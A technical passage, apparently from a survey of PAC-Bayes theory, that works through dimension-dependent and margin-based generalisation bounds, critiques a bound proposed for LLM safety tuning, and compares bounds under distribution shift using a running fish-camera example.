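Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success can't settle the choice of prior either. Someone who trusts a prior because it worked on earlier problems is generalising from those problems to the next one, and the same counting argument applies to that generalisation. They propose Solomonoff induction, a prior over all computer programs that favours short ones, but let the programs consult everything the learner already knows. They prove that its total log loss on any binary sequence exceeds a rival's by at most a constant plus the information that the rival's code contains about the sequence beyond what the learner already had. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the predictor and that the guarantee fails if we count mistakes instead of log loss. On some sequences the predictor is wrong at every step, although either always guessing 0 or always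 guessing 1 would be right at least half the time.

One possible reply is that the prior needs no defence, given how people use PAC-Bayes bounds. Guedj, lecturing before the paper appeared, stressed that the bounds hold for any prior and any data distribution, whereas the conclusions of Bayesian inference depend on the choice of prior. If the prior was a poor choice, the trainer will see a large bound, and a bound of 3% certifies the predictor whatever the reason for the prior. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald made a related point about no-free-lunch theorems in 2021, arguing that many learning methods take a model as an input alongside the data, and that theory can justify the method relative to that model without claiming that the model is right. Ebtekar and colleagues think this leaves the important choice to human design, which becomes harder to defend as systems take on more general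 tasks.

The reply works for certificates, because we can check a bound after training without defending the prior. But to predict that the bound will be small, or to explain why it keeps being small on new problems, we have to assume something about which predictors do well on real problems.

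## Where the square root of d over n comes from

For a model with real-valued weights, a PAC-Bayes bound usually contains a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithm, where $d$ is the number of weights. The dimension enters when we choose Gaussian distributions for the prior and posterior, and when we estimate how much damage random noise in the weights can do, since the theorem itself does not contain $d$.

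### One Gaussian for each weight

Suppose training returns a weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries and length at most $B$. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and is *$L$-Lipschitz* in the weights, which means that moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the loss on any example by at most $Lr$. Take the prior $P = N(0, \sigma^2 I)$, an independent Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight, and the posterior $Q = N(w, s^2 I)$. Their divergence is

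$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac d2\Big[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big].$$

The first part penalises distance from the centre of the prior, and the second penalises precision, growing as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior.

Set $\sigma^2 = B^2/d$, so that a weight vector drawn from the prior has length about $B$, and $s^2 = \sigma^2/n$. The distance charge is then at most $d/2$, which the $-1$ in the brackets cancels, and

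$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le \tfrac12\Big(d\ln n + \frac dn\Big).$$

Almost all of the KL divergence comes from how precisely the posterior specifies the weights. The posterior for each weight is $\sqrt n$ times narrower than its prior, which adds $\ln\sqrt n$ nats. With 10,000 examples, that is 4.6 nats per weight, even for a weight that hardly affects the predictions.

The noise in the weights has an average length of at most $s\sqrt d = B/\sqrt n$, so it raises the training loss by at most $LB/\sqrt n$. Going back from the noisy predictor to the fixed weights $w$ costs the same again. The bound for the fixed predictor is therefore

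$$R(w) \le \hat R(w) + \frac{2LB}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac12(d\ln n + d/n) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For large $d$, the last term is close to $\tfrac12\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$. With a million weights, it falls below 1 at about 3.8 million examples and reaches 0.05 at about 2 billion.

A wider posterior helps a little. With $s^2 = \sigma^2 d/n$, the factor $\ln n$ becomes $\ln(n/d)$, and 650 million examples are enough for a complexity term of 0.05. But the noise then adds $LB\sqrt{d/n}$, or about $0.04LB$, each time we account for it.

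We could also try to avoid the precision charge by giving the posterior the same variance as the prior. The divergence is then $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, with no $d$ in it, but the noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$. Leaving aside the confidence term, the noisy predictor's risk exceeds the training loss of $w$ by at most

$$L\sigma\sqrt d + \frac{B}{2\sigma\sqrt n}.$$

As $\sigma$ increases, the first part grows and the second shrinks. The best compromise is $\sigma^2 = B/(2L\sqrt{dn})$, which gives $\sqrt{2LB}\,(d/n)^{1/4}$. This rate is much slower. With $LB = 1$ and a million weights, reaching 0.05 would take 640 billion examples.

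Both calculations count the full length of the noise, as though the loss on a single example could respond to all $d$ directions at once. This is true of some models but far too pessimistic for others.

### When the dimension is unavoidable

The classical lower bounds show that no dimension-free bound can be small on every distribution. To see why, let $d$ now stand for the VC dimension of a class, and take $d$ points that the class shatters. For each point, a fair coin toss decides in advance which label is more likely. Each draw from the hard distribution then picks one of the points uniformly and gives it the more likely label with probability $\tfrac12 + g$.

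Because the class shatters the points, some predictor in it gives the favoured label at every point. The learner has to find that predictor from about $n/d$ tosses per point, and the tosses at one point give no information about the others. No method beats taking the majority label at each point. Each point where the learner picks the wrong label adds $2g/d$ to its risk. With $g = 0.05$ and 100 tosses per point, the majority label is wrong at about 16% of the points, so the learner's risk is 1.6 percentage points above the best in the class. If $d$ is a million, 100 tosses per point require 100 million examples.

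Telling which way a coin is biased takes on the order of $1/g^2$ tosses. For the hardest $g$ at a given sample size, the excess risk is about $0.17\sqrt{d/n}$, so guaranteeing an excess of at most $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With the constant included, a VC dimension of one million and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ require roughly 12 million examples. The Gaussian calculation gave a far larger number, but both requirements grow at least in proportion to $d$.

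If some predictor in the class makes no mistakes, the number of examples required drops to order $d/\varepsilon$. The proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses $d+1$ shattered points. One has probability $1 - 4\varepsilon$, and the other $d$ share the remaining $4\varepsilon$ equally. Any labeling of these rare points is possible, so suppose their labels are fixed in advance by fair coin flips. After $d/(8\varepsilon)$ examples, each rare point has appeared 0.5 times on average, and the learner has not seen about 61% of them. It can only guess the labels of those unseen points and gets half wrong on average, so its risk is about $1.2\varepsilon$.

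Learners can match or nearly match these lower bounds. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the classical upper bound for any learner that fits the sample perfectly, of order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, and credits Hanneke with an algorithm that removed the factor $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in 2016. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), that factor is unavoidable for learners that must return a member of the class, and Hanneke's algorithm avoids it by returning predictors from outside the class. With noisy labels, minimising the training error already achieves the best possible order, so returning predictors from outside the class does not improve it.

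In these hard cases the learner has to find out a separate fact about each of $d$ points, and learning these facts moves a PAC-Bayes posterior away from the prior. With a uniform prior over the $2^d$ labellings, a posterior concentrated on one labelling has a KL divergence of $d\ln 2$ nats from the prior. On easier data, the posterior may not have to move so far.

### The margin bound

Linear predictors are the clearest example. Suppose the inputs are scaled so that $\|x\| \le 1$, and a linear predictor guesses the label $y = \pm1$ from the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, where $w$ has length 1. Suppose also that every training example has margin at least $\gamma$, meaning that $y\langle w, x\rangle \ge \gamma$.

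Take the prior $N(0, I)$ and the posterior $N(\mu w, I)$ for some $\mu > 0$. The variances are equal, so the divergence is just $\mu^2/2$. A weight vector drawn from the posterior is $u = \mu w + z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise in all $d$ coordinates, and

$$\langle u, x\rangle = \mu\langle w, x\rangle + \langle z, x\rangle.$$

The noise affects this prediction only through $\langle z, x\rangle$, which is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\|x\| \le 1$, whatever the value of $d$. To flip the label of a training example, it has to exceed $\mu\gamma$ in the wrong direction. Setting $\mu = \sqrt{2\ln n}/\gamma$ makes the probability of that at most $1/(2n)$, and the divergence is

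$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\ln n}{\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this is 1,151 nats. At 95% confidence, the error term in the square-root form is about 0.08, and the small-kl form bounds the noisy predictor's risk by 1.2%. These figures do not depend on the number of input coordinates.

The theorem covers every $\mu$ at once, so we can accept more noise to get a slightly better bound. With $\mu = 30$, the noisy predictor mislabels at most 0.13% of the training examples on average, the divergence falls to 450 nats, and the small-kl bound is 0.84%. In a million coordinates, the noise vector has length about 1,000 while $\mu w$ has length 30, so the drawn weight vector is almost perpendicular to the trained one. It still gives nearly all the training examples the same labels.

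*PAC-Bayes & Margins* (Langford and Shawe-Taylor, 2002) uses a slightly different posterior. It equals the prior in every direction perpendicular to $w$, and along $w$ it keeps only the part of the Gaussian beyond $\mu$. Its divergence from the prior is the negative logarithm of that tail's probability, or 454 nats at $\mu = 30$. The paper also shows how to get back to the original predictor. For every draw $\mu w + z$ there is an equally likely draw $\mu w - z$, and since the two average to $\mu w$, at least one of them agrees with $w$ on any input. The majority vote over the posterior is therefore the original predictor, and its risk is at most twice that of the noisy one, so at most 1.7% in the example.

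The shifted Gaussian comes from *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021), which bounds the fixed predictor's error without doubling. When all training examples have margin at least $\gamma$, the bound is $(8\ln n/\gamma^2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. In the example this is 9.2%, which is looser than the bound obtained by doubling. The approach helps when many training examples fall short of the margin, because doubling would then also double a large training error. Biggs and Guedj report that their bound has the same order as a lower bound that Grønlund and colleagues proved in 2020.

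The quantity that replaces the dimension is $1/\gamma^2$, and the older theory makes the same exchange. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the VC dimension of linear predictors with margin at least $\gamma$, on inputs within a ball of radius $R$, as essentially at most $\min\{d, 4R^2/\gamma^2\} + 1$. For $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ this is 401 once $d$ reaches 400. (Sample compression leads to margin bounds too, by another route.)

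But the margin depends on the data, and in high dimensions it may not be large. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, a typical $\langle w, x\rangle$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. Putting $\gamma = 1/\sqrt d$ into the formula gives a divergence of $d\ln n$, which again grows with the dimension.

The argument also relies on allowing the noise to change the output by more than $\gamma/2$ occasionally. Biggs and Guedj prove that if every draw from the posterior must stay within $\gamma/2$ of the original output on every possible input, then for any prior there is some predictor whose divergence is at least of order $d$. Such draws must all lie in a ball of radius $\gamma/2$ around $w$. The unit ball contains at least $(1/\gamma)^d$ centres whose balls do not overlap, so at least one of those balls has prior probability at most $\gamma^d$. A posterior confined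 to that ball has a divergence of at least $d\ln(1/\gamma)$ nats from the prior, or $2.3d$ for $\gamma = 0.1$. Gaussian noise is not subject to this bound because each draw is badly wrong on some input, though few draws are badly wrong on any given input.

Linear predictors are a favourable case because the loss on each example depends on the weights only through a single number. For general convex losses, some problems require on the order of $d$ examples for uniform convergence, and the trainer must rely on algorithmic stability instead.

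### Traces and effective dimension

Catoni and Giulini (2017), in *Dimension-free PAC-Bayesian bounds for matrices, vectors, and linear least squares regression*, apply the same idea to estimating the mean of a random vector $X$ from $n$ copies. For each direction $\theta$ of length 1, they estimate the component $\langle\theta, \mathbb{E}X\rangle$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in every direction at once is at most

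$$\sqrt{\frac Tn} + \sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T = \mathbb{E}\|X\|^2$ and $v$ is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}\langle\theta, X\rangle^2$ over all directions. If $X$ has mean zero, $T$ is the trace of its covariance matrix, the sum of the variances of its coordinates, and $v$ is the largest variance in any direction.

The prior in their proof is $N(0, I/\beta)$ and the posterior for direction $\theta$ is $N(\theta, I/\beta)$, so the divergence is $\beta/2$ in any dimension. Averaging $\langle\theta', X\rangle^2$ over the posterior gives $\langle\theta, X\rangle^2 + \|X\|^2/\beta$, whose expectation is at most $v + T/\beta$, so the noise adds a term proportional to the trace. Choosing $\beta$ to balance this term against the divergence produces the term $\sqrt{T/n}$.

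With a million coordinates of variance 1, $T$ is a million and the first term is the familiar $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the variance of the $i$-th coordinate is instead $1/i^2$, then $T$ is about 1.64, $v$ is 1, and with 10,000 examples the error in every direction is at most 0.037 at 95% confidence. The result needs only finite second moments, because the estimator shrinks extreme values before averaging. For a plain average under that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality gives $\sqrt{T/(n\delta)}$, which is $1{,}000\sqrt{T/n}$ for a failure probability of one in a million. In Catoni and Giulini's bound, $\ln(1/\delta)$ multiplies only $v$, so the same confidence adds $5.3\sqrt{v/n}$. Their estimator does, however, require known upper limits on $T$ and $v$.

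The ratio of a matrix's trace to its largest eigenvalue is one common definition of *effective dimension*. A matrix with 1,000 equal positive eigenvalues and zeros elsewhere has an effective dimension of 1,000, however large the matrix is. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) uses this ratio for predictors that depend smoothly on their weights, with the matrix $H$ of second derivatives in place of the covariance. If we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, the slope adds a single Gaussian number to the output, as in the linear case, and the curvature adds a shift that averages $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$.

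Posteriors in that paper can also have a different variance for each weight, narrower than the prior's only where the curvature requires it. This can make the KL divergence much smaller. For a million weights and 100,000 examples, narrowing every variance by a factor of $n$ adds 5.3 million nats. Narrowing only 1,000 of them adds 5,256 nats, which contributes a term of 0.16 to the bound. But the distance term no longer cancels. With $\sigma^2 = B^2/d$ it can be as high as 500,000 nats, which is too much for 100,000 examples. Raising $\sigma^2$ to $B^2/1000$ lowers that maximum to 500 nats, but this works only if the other 999,000 weights can tolerate that much noise.

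Catoni had already defined a dimension without counting weights. In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), he calls a problem parametric if the average excess risk under his localised prior, which has the factor $e^{-\beta R(h)}$, is at most $d/\beta$ for some constant $d$. If the starting prior is flat and the risk is quadratic in $k$ directions and constant in the rest, each quadratic direction contributes $1/(2\beta)$ to the average and the others contribute nothing, so Catoni's $d$ is $k/2$. Under a standard condition on label noise, he derives a bound whose dependence on $n$ is the best possible in the worst case.

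Another reason to distrust quantities computed from a neural network's weights is that different weights can give the same function. In a network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = w_2\max(w_1x, 0)$, multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, point out that such rescaling can nonetheless make the divergence arbitrarily large. If both weights start at 1, the prior is standard Gaussian and each weight's posterior standard deviation equals its size, then rescaling by 10 raises the divergence from 1 nat to 99.

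The divergence between the resulting distributions over functions would not have this defect and is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights, but nobody knows how to compute it for networks of realistic size. Rouchouse and colleagues instead search for the rescaling that minimizes the divergence between the distributions over weights. On image classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, this typically cut the divergence by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, and made some vacuous bounds informative.

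### A bound for safety tuning

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for language models that replaces $d$ with the size of a "safety-critical" subspace. Safety tuning often trains a model to prefer the safer of two responses. Their method, ShaPO, minimises the loss under the worst small change to a selected set of weights. To select them, they train a linear probe on the model's final-layer activations to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. They then keep the 1% of *value vectors* (the vectors that units inside the model add to its activations) that align best with the probe. When they perturbed the weights, fewer than 0.5% of the units accounted for over 80% of the rise in the worst-case loss.

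Their bound on the gap between the true and the training loss is

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_S\ln(1+\sigma^2\lambda)}{n}}\right) + L_R\,\rho_R.$$

Here $d_S$ is the number of selected weights, $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the loss along them, and $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance. The second term covers the remaining weights, where $\rho_R$ is the size of the noise in those weights and $L_R$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to them.

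The derivation assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is Lipschitz in the unselected weights. It also assumes that, near the trained values of the selected weights, the loss is convex in those weights and a quadratic approximation to it is accurate. The preference losses that ShaPO trains on have no upper bound, so the first assumption fails unless they are clipped.

A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues define both the prior and the posterior as distributions over perturbations of the trained weights. This makes the prior's centre depend on the training data, which the PAC-Bayes theorem does not allow. It also makes the distance between the two centres zero, so the distance term disappears from the bound. A model that had memorised its training set would therefore get the same bound as one that had learned something general, as long as the curvature and the noise term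 were the same.

Llama 3 8B, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, has 32 layers, each with 14,336 value vectors of 4,096 numbers, so 1% of the vectors contain about 19 million weights. The training set has about 30,000 pairs, and the largest curvature they report after tuning is 6.2. With the constants from their derivation, the first term is about 3.1 for a prior standard deviation of 0.1, 0.31 for 0.01 and 0.03 for 0.001, so we can make it as small as we like by narrowing the prior.

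A valid prior would be centred on the weights before tuning, and narrowing it would then increase the distance term. If tuning had moved the weights by a total distance of 1, that term would be 5,000 nats at a standard deviation of 0.01 and 500,000 nats at 0.001, which would make the bound vacuous for 30,000 pairs. The paper does not report how far the weights moved or a value for the bound.

The other gap concerns the remaining weights. If the posterior keeps the prior's noise in them, they add no precision charge, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in nearly 8 billion weights has a length of about 900. The term $L_R\rho_R$ is then the $L\sigma\sqrt d$ of the equal-variance calculation, with $d$ close to the full dimension, and more data does not reduce it. If the posterior is narrower than the prior in those weights, the divergence must include a precision charge for each of them,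 which the formula omits. The bound could still be small if the loss hardly responded to the remaining weights, but Yang and colleagues do not measure $L_R$.

Their experiments are better evidence about the method than about the bound. On Llama 3 8B with a standard preference loss, they compared no flattening of the loss, flattening along all weights, and flattening along the selected ones. On held-out prompts from the training benchmark, one automated judge counted 26.6%, 25.6% and 27.3% of attacks as successful, respectively. Averaged over four other benchmarks, the rates were 28.8%, 26.8% and 26.3%. Selective flattening therefore had a small advantage on new kinds of prompt, which the bound does not cover, but none on the training distribution, which it does cover.

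## PAC-Bayes bounds when the test distribution differs

Every bound so far limits the risk on the source distribution, $D_s$, but people use the predictor on the target distribution, $D_t$. The risks on them are $R_s$ and $R_t$, and $\hat R_s$ is the empirical risk on $n$ source examples. For any posterior $Q$,

$$R_t(Q) = \hat R_s(Q) + \big[R_s(Q) - \hat R_s(Q)\big] + \big[R_t(Q) - R_s(Q)\big].$$

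The first bracket is the estimation error, which the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds and which shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the *shift term*, which does not contain $n$, so more source examples do not reduce it. For a loss between 0 and 1, it can be as large as the total variation distance between $D_s$ and $D_t$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A tighter bound requires some knowledge of how the distributions differ. The bounds in this section require different kinds of knowledge, only some of which can come from unlabelled target data.

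One example illustrates most of these bounds. The bass camera takes clear and murky pictures. Murky pictures make up 10% of the source distribution and 50% of the target distribution, which is collected after heavy rain. The distribution of pictures within each type stays the same, as does the true label of any given picture. A randomised predictor mislabels 1% of clear pictures and 11% of murky ones, so its source risk is 2% and its target risk is 6%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.4, and adding it to the source risk guarantees only that the target risk is at most 42%.

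### Disagreement between voters

Draw two predictors from $Q$ independently and show both the same input. Let $v$ be the probability that they disagree and $j$ the probability that both are wrong. With two classes, exactly one of them is wrong when they disagree, so the expected number of errors is $v + 2j$. It is also twice the risk, which gives

$$R(Q) = \tfrac12 v(Q) + j(Q).$$

We can measure $v$ without labels, even on the target. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, subtract this identity on the source from the same identity on the target and obtain

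$$R_t(Q) \le R_s(Q) + \tfrac12\,|v_t(Q) - v_s(Q)| + |j_t(Q) - j_s(Q)|.$$

The last term requires target labels. Germain and colleagues assume it is small and leave it out of the objective their learning algorithm minimises.

Suppose that, in the example, two voters disagree on 1% of clear pictures and 12% of murky ones, and are both wrong on 0.5% and 5%, respectively. Then $v$ rises from 2.1% to 6.5% and $j$ from 0.95% to 2.75%. The bound is $2 + 2.2 + 1.8 = 6.0\%$, which equals the true target risk because both quantities rose. Without the last term, the bound would be 4.2%, which is below the true risk. Omitting this term can cause a much larger error. If every voter had learned the red-pixel rule $x \oplus y$, the voters would never disagree on either distribution, and the omitted term would account for the whole rise in risk from 0 to 100%.

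The bound is an averaged version of an older one by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which takes the largest change in disagreement over all pairs of predictors in the class. Estimating that maximum from samples brings in the VC dimension. The average over $Q$ is never larger than the maximum, and we can estimate it by applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to pairs of predictors, which doubles the KL divergence. However, the PAC-Bayes version has an unmeasurable term that changes with $Q$, so minimising the measurable terms may increase it. The older bound avoids this problem because its unmeasurable term, the combined source and target risk of the best predictor in the class, does not depend on the predictor we choose.

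### Density ratios

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, had already found a way round this problem. They measure the disagreement directly on the target and carry over only the joint error $j$ from the source. Let $r = D_t/D_s$ be the *density ratio*, which says how many times more likely an example is under the target. The target joint error is the source average of $r$ times the indicator that both voters are wrong, plus a contribution from examples that the source never produces. Hölder's inequality separates $r$ from the errors. For any $q > 1$,

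$$R_t(Q) \le \tfrac12 v_t(Q) + \beta_q\, j_s(Q)^{1-1/q} + \eta, \qquad \beta_q = \big(\mathbb{E}_{D_s}[r^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $\eta$ is at most the probability that the target produces an example that is impossible under the source. As $q$ grows, $\beta_q$ approaches the largest value of $r$ and the exponent approaches 1.

In the example, $r$ is 5 for murky pictures and 0.56 for clear ones, and $\eta$ is zero. With $q = \infty$, the bound is $3.25 + 5 \times 0.95 = 8.0\%$. With $q = 2$, the factor $\beta_2$ is only 1.67, but the bound rises to 19.5% because it uses the square root of the joint error, which is 9.7% when the joint error is 0.95%.

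A trainer can estimate $v_t$ from unlabelled target data and $j_s$ from labelled source data. In general, $\beta_q$ and $\eta$ are unknown, but they are the same for every posterior, so we can ignore $\eta$ while training and treat $\beta_q$ as a setting to tune. A certificate still needs values for both. They are easier to estimate under *covariate shift*, where the inputs change in frequency but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The ratio then depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled data from the source and target are enough in principle. For the red-pixel rule on a target with only yellow pixels, $\eta$ can be as large as 1, and the bound is rightly vacuous.

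With finite samples, the shift also magnifies the estimation error, because $\beta_\infty$ multiplies everything that comes from the source sample. With 10,000 labelled source pictures, 10,000 unlabelled target pictures, a divergence of 100 nats and 95% confidence, the guarantee is about 29% instead of 8%. Most of the increase comes from multiplying the uncertainty about $j_s$ by five. The calculation assumes that the sample averages equal the true values and that the trainer fixed good settings for Catoni's bound in advance.

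For linear predictors, Germain and colleagues turned the bound into a learning algorithm, DALC. The voters are Gaussian perturbations of a weight vector, and they disagree most about inputs near the decision boundary. Minimising target disagreement therefore moves the boundary into regions where target inputs are sparse, even if this adds a few errors on the source. This helps when each class forms its own cluster in the target. But if a whole cluster lies on the wrong side of the boundary, the voters can agree on its label and all be wrong.

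### A budget for the shift

We can instead state in advance how far the target may be from the source, and ask for a guarantee on every target within that distance. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, do this for robot controllers. An example in their setting is a whole environment, such as a room with obstacles, and the loss is 1 if the robot collides with something. They assume that $\mathrm{KL}(D_t\|D_s) \le B$ for a stated budget $B$, and apply the change of measure inequality to examples, where the PAC-Bayes proof applied it to predictors:

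$$R_t(Q) \le B + \ln \mathbb{E}_{D_s}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[e^{\mathrm{loss}}\big].$$

The final certificate uses a tighter relation, $\mathrm{kl}(R_t(Q), R_s(Q)) \le B$. It holds because reducing an example to its loss cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. The small-kl bound first gives the largest source risk compatible with the training data, and the budget $B$ then gives the largest target risk compatible with that source risk.

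The divergence between the two river distributions is 0.51 nats. With a source risk of exactly 2%, the kl relation allows a target risk of up to 27.8%, and the exponential form allows up to 54%. The table shows how the bounds change with the share of murky pictures in the target, assuming unlimited data and the correct values of $\beta_\infty$ and $B$.

| Murky share of target | True target risk | Disagreement bound, joint-error term dropped | Density-ratio bound, $q=\infty$ | KL budget |
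|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 27.8% |
| 100% | 11.0% | 7.0% | 15.5% | 73.5% |

The KL-budget bound is the loosest because it uses the least information. It must hold for every target distribution within the budget, including one that concentrates on the pictures the predictor gets wrong.

Majumdar and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated vehicle that steers around cylindrical obstacles. Larger cylinders were more common in the test environments than in the training ones, which gave a divergence of 0.0819 nats. After 5,000 training environments, the bound guaranteed a collision rate of at most 19.7% on any distribution within that divergence of the training distribution, and the measured rate on the test distribution was about 8%. With 10,000 environments, the guarantee improved only to 18.5%. Ordinary training reached a collision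 rate of about 5.4% on the training distribution, but a policy with that rate could still collide nearly 17% of the time on another distribution within the same divergence, however many environments it had trained on. Majumdar and colleagues knew the divergence because they had designed both distributions, whereas someone deploying a robot in real buildings would have to guess it.

The 2020 paper's argument covers a wider family, the *f-divergences*, each of which averages a function of the density ratio over the source. Such an average leaves out examples that the source never produces. If even one in a million target examples is of this kind, the KL divergence is infinite, so no finite budget covers that target.

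### Sensitivity to the input

The *Wasserstein distance* stays finite in such cases. It is the smallest average distance by which we would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. If the loss of predictor $h$ changes by at most $L(h)$ per unit of distance moved, then a target within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the source can raise its risk by at most $\rho L(h)$. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, combine this with a PAC-Bayes bound for unbounded losses:

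$$R_t(Q) \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[\hat R_s(h) + \rho L(h)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\sigma(h)^2]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}}.$$

The loss of $h$ on source examples must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma(h)$. The trainer has to choose $\rho$, but can calculate $L(h)$ from the predictor. In the application, $h$ is a controller for a linear system, and a matrix maps disturbances to the system's weighted states and control inputs. $L(h)$ is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. If the disturbances are Gaussian, $\sigma(h)$ is the same factor after scaling by their covariance, so the trainer has to know that covariance or an upper bound on it.

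Because the penalty depends on $h$, training can reduce it by making the controller less sensitive. With a KL budget, training can reduce the penalty only by reducing the source risk.

The 0–1 loss is unsuitable here because it jumps at the decision boundary. For a linear predictor with a weight vector of length 1, we can replace it with a loss that is 1 on every mistake and falls steadily to 0 as the margin grows to $\gamma$. This loss has Lipschitz constant $L = 1/\gamma$. If it averages 2% on the source, $\gamma = 0.1$, and a slightly dirty lens moves each picture's measurements by 0.005 on average, the target risk is at most $2 + 5 = 7\%$, even if none of the new pictures could have occurred in the source. In the clear-and-murky example, 40% of the pictures have to change type. If each of those moves by 0.3, then $\rho = 0.12$ and the penalty is 120 percentage points, so the bound is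 vacuous, whereas the density-ratio bound gave 8%. Wasserstein bounds therefore suit small changes to many examples, while density-ratio bounds suit changes in how often familiar examples occur.

Herceg and Antunes ran a numerical test on a system with two state variables over ten time steps. Each disturbance was a list of 22 Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 0.02. When they shifted the mean of the test disturbances, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound fell below the measured test cost at every sample size. With a radius of $\rho = 0.08$, the bound held, and the resulting controller also had a lower cost under the shift. This radius is nearly as large as a typical disturbance, which has length $0.02\sqrt{22} \approx 0.094$. They chose a shift within the radius, so the test checks the theorem but doesn't help anyone choose $\rho$.

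### Reweighting the source examples

Under covariate shift, a trainer who knew the density ratio could remove the shift term altogether, because

$$R_t(h) = \mathbb{E}_{D_s}\big[r(x)\,\mathrm{loss}(h(x), y)\big]$$

whenever the source covers the target. Counting each murky picture five times and each clear one 0.56 times gives $0.9 \times 0.56 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5 \times 11\% = 6\%$, which is the target risk. In practice the trainer has to estimate the ratio. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network $\hat r$ for the purpose. A correct ratio averages 1 over the source, and they impose this as a hard constraint. They can also require the reweighted source to match the target's averages of chosen functions of the input, and they penalise large weights.

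Write $\hat R_{\hat r}(Q)$ for the weighted average loss on the source sample. Their bound for losses between 0 and 1 is

$$R_t(Q) \le \hat R_{\hat r}(Q) + \mathbb{E}_{D_s}|r - \hat r| + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln n + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The middle term is now the shift term, and it measures the error in the estimated ratio, not the size of the shift. More labelled source data reduces it only if the estimate of the ratio also improves, and computing it requires knowing $r$. It can also be pessimistic. If the trainer took the murky share of the target to be 40% instead of 50%, the weighted risk would be 5.0%, one point too low, but the middle term would add 20 points.

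The theorem also assumes that the weighted loss never exceeds 1. This can hold under a shift if the loss is small wherever the weight is large, but the 0–1 loss equals 1 on every mistake. With that loss, the weight can't exceed 1 either, and since it averages 1, it must equal 1 everywhere, which means that there is no shift. To use the theorem under a shift, we have to divide the weighted loss by the largest weight $W$ and multiply the result by $W$ at the end, which makes the square-root term $W$ times larger. With $W = 5$, $n = 10{,}000$ and a divergence of 100 nats, that term rises from 7.6 to 38 percentage points. The small-kl form is much better, and gives a total of about 18% if the weights are exactly right.

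Large weights also make the estimate depend mostly on fewer examples. A common measure of this, the *effective sample size*, is $n$ divided by the average squared weight, which here is 3,600 of the 10,000 pictures. Clipping the largest weights makes the estimate more stable, but moves $\hat r$ away from $r$ wherever the true ratio is above the limit.

The paper also gives a bound that holds simultaneously for all sample sizes above some minimum. Someone training a model can therefore monitor the bound as data arrive and stop when it is low enough. The extra penalty for covering all these sample sizes grows only as $\sqrt{\ln\ln n}$.

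Enabe and Provasi fixed their evaluation criteria in advance and ran two sets of experiments. One used Gaussian distributions with different means, for which the true ratio has a formula. The other used public tabular datasets with natural shifts. Predictors trained with the learned weights made fewer target errors than those trained without weights or with older ratio estimators, and the bound for all sample sizes held. The bound for a single fixed sample size failed its coverage criterion once. Coverage varied across data splits with how much the labels themselves had shifted, which reweighting by inputs cannot correct. Enabe and Provasi conclude that the covariate-shift assumption had failed, not the theorem. This distinction doesn't help a user, who can't check the assumption with unlabelled data.

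### Where the dimension returns

None of these bounds contains a count of parameters, but the number of input coordinates, here $d$, can come back through the shift term.

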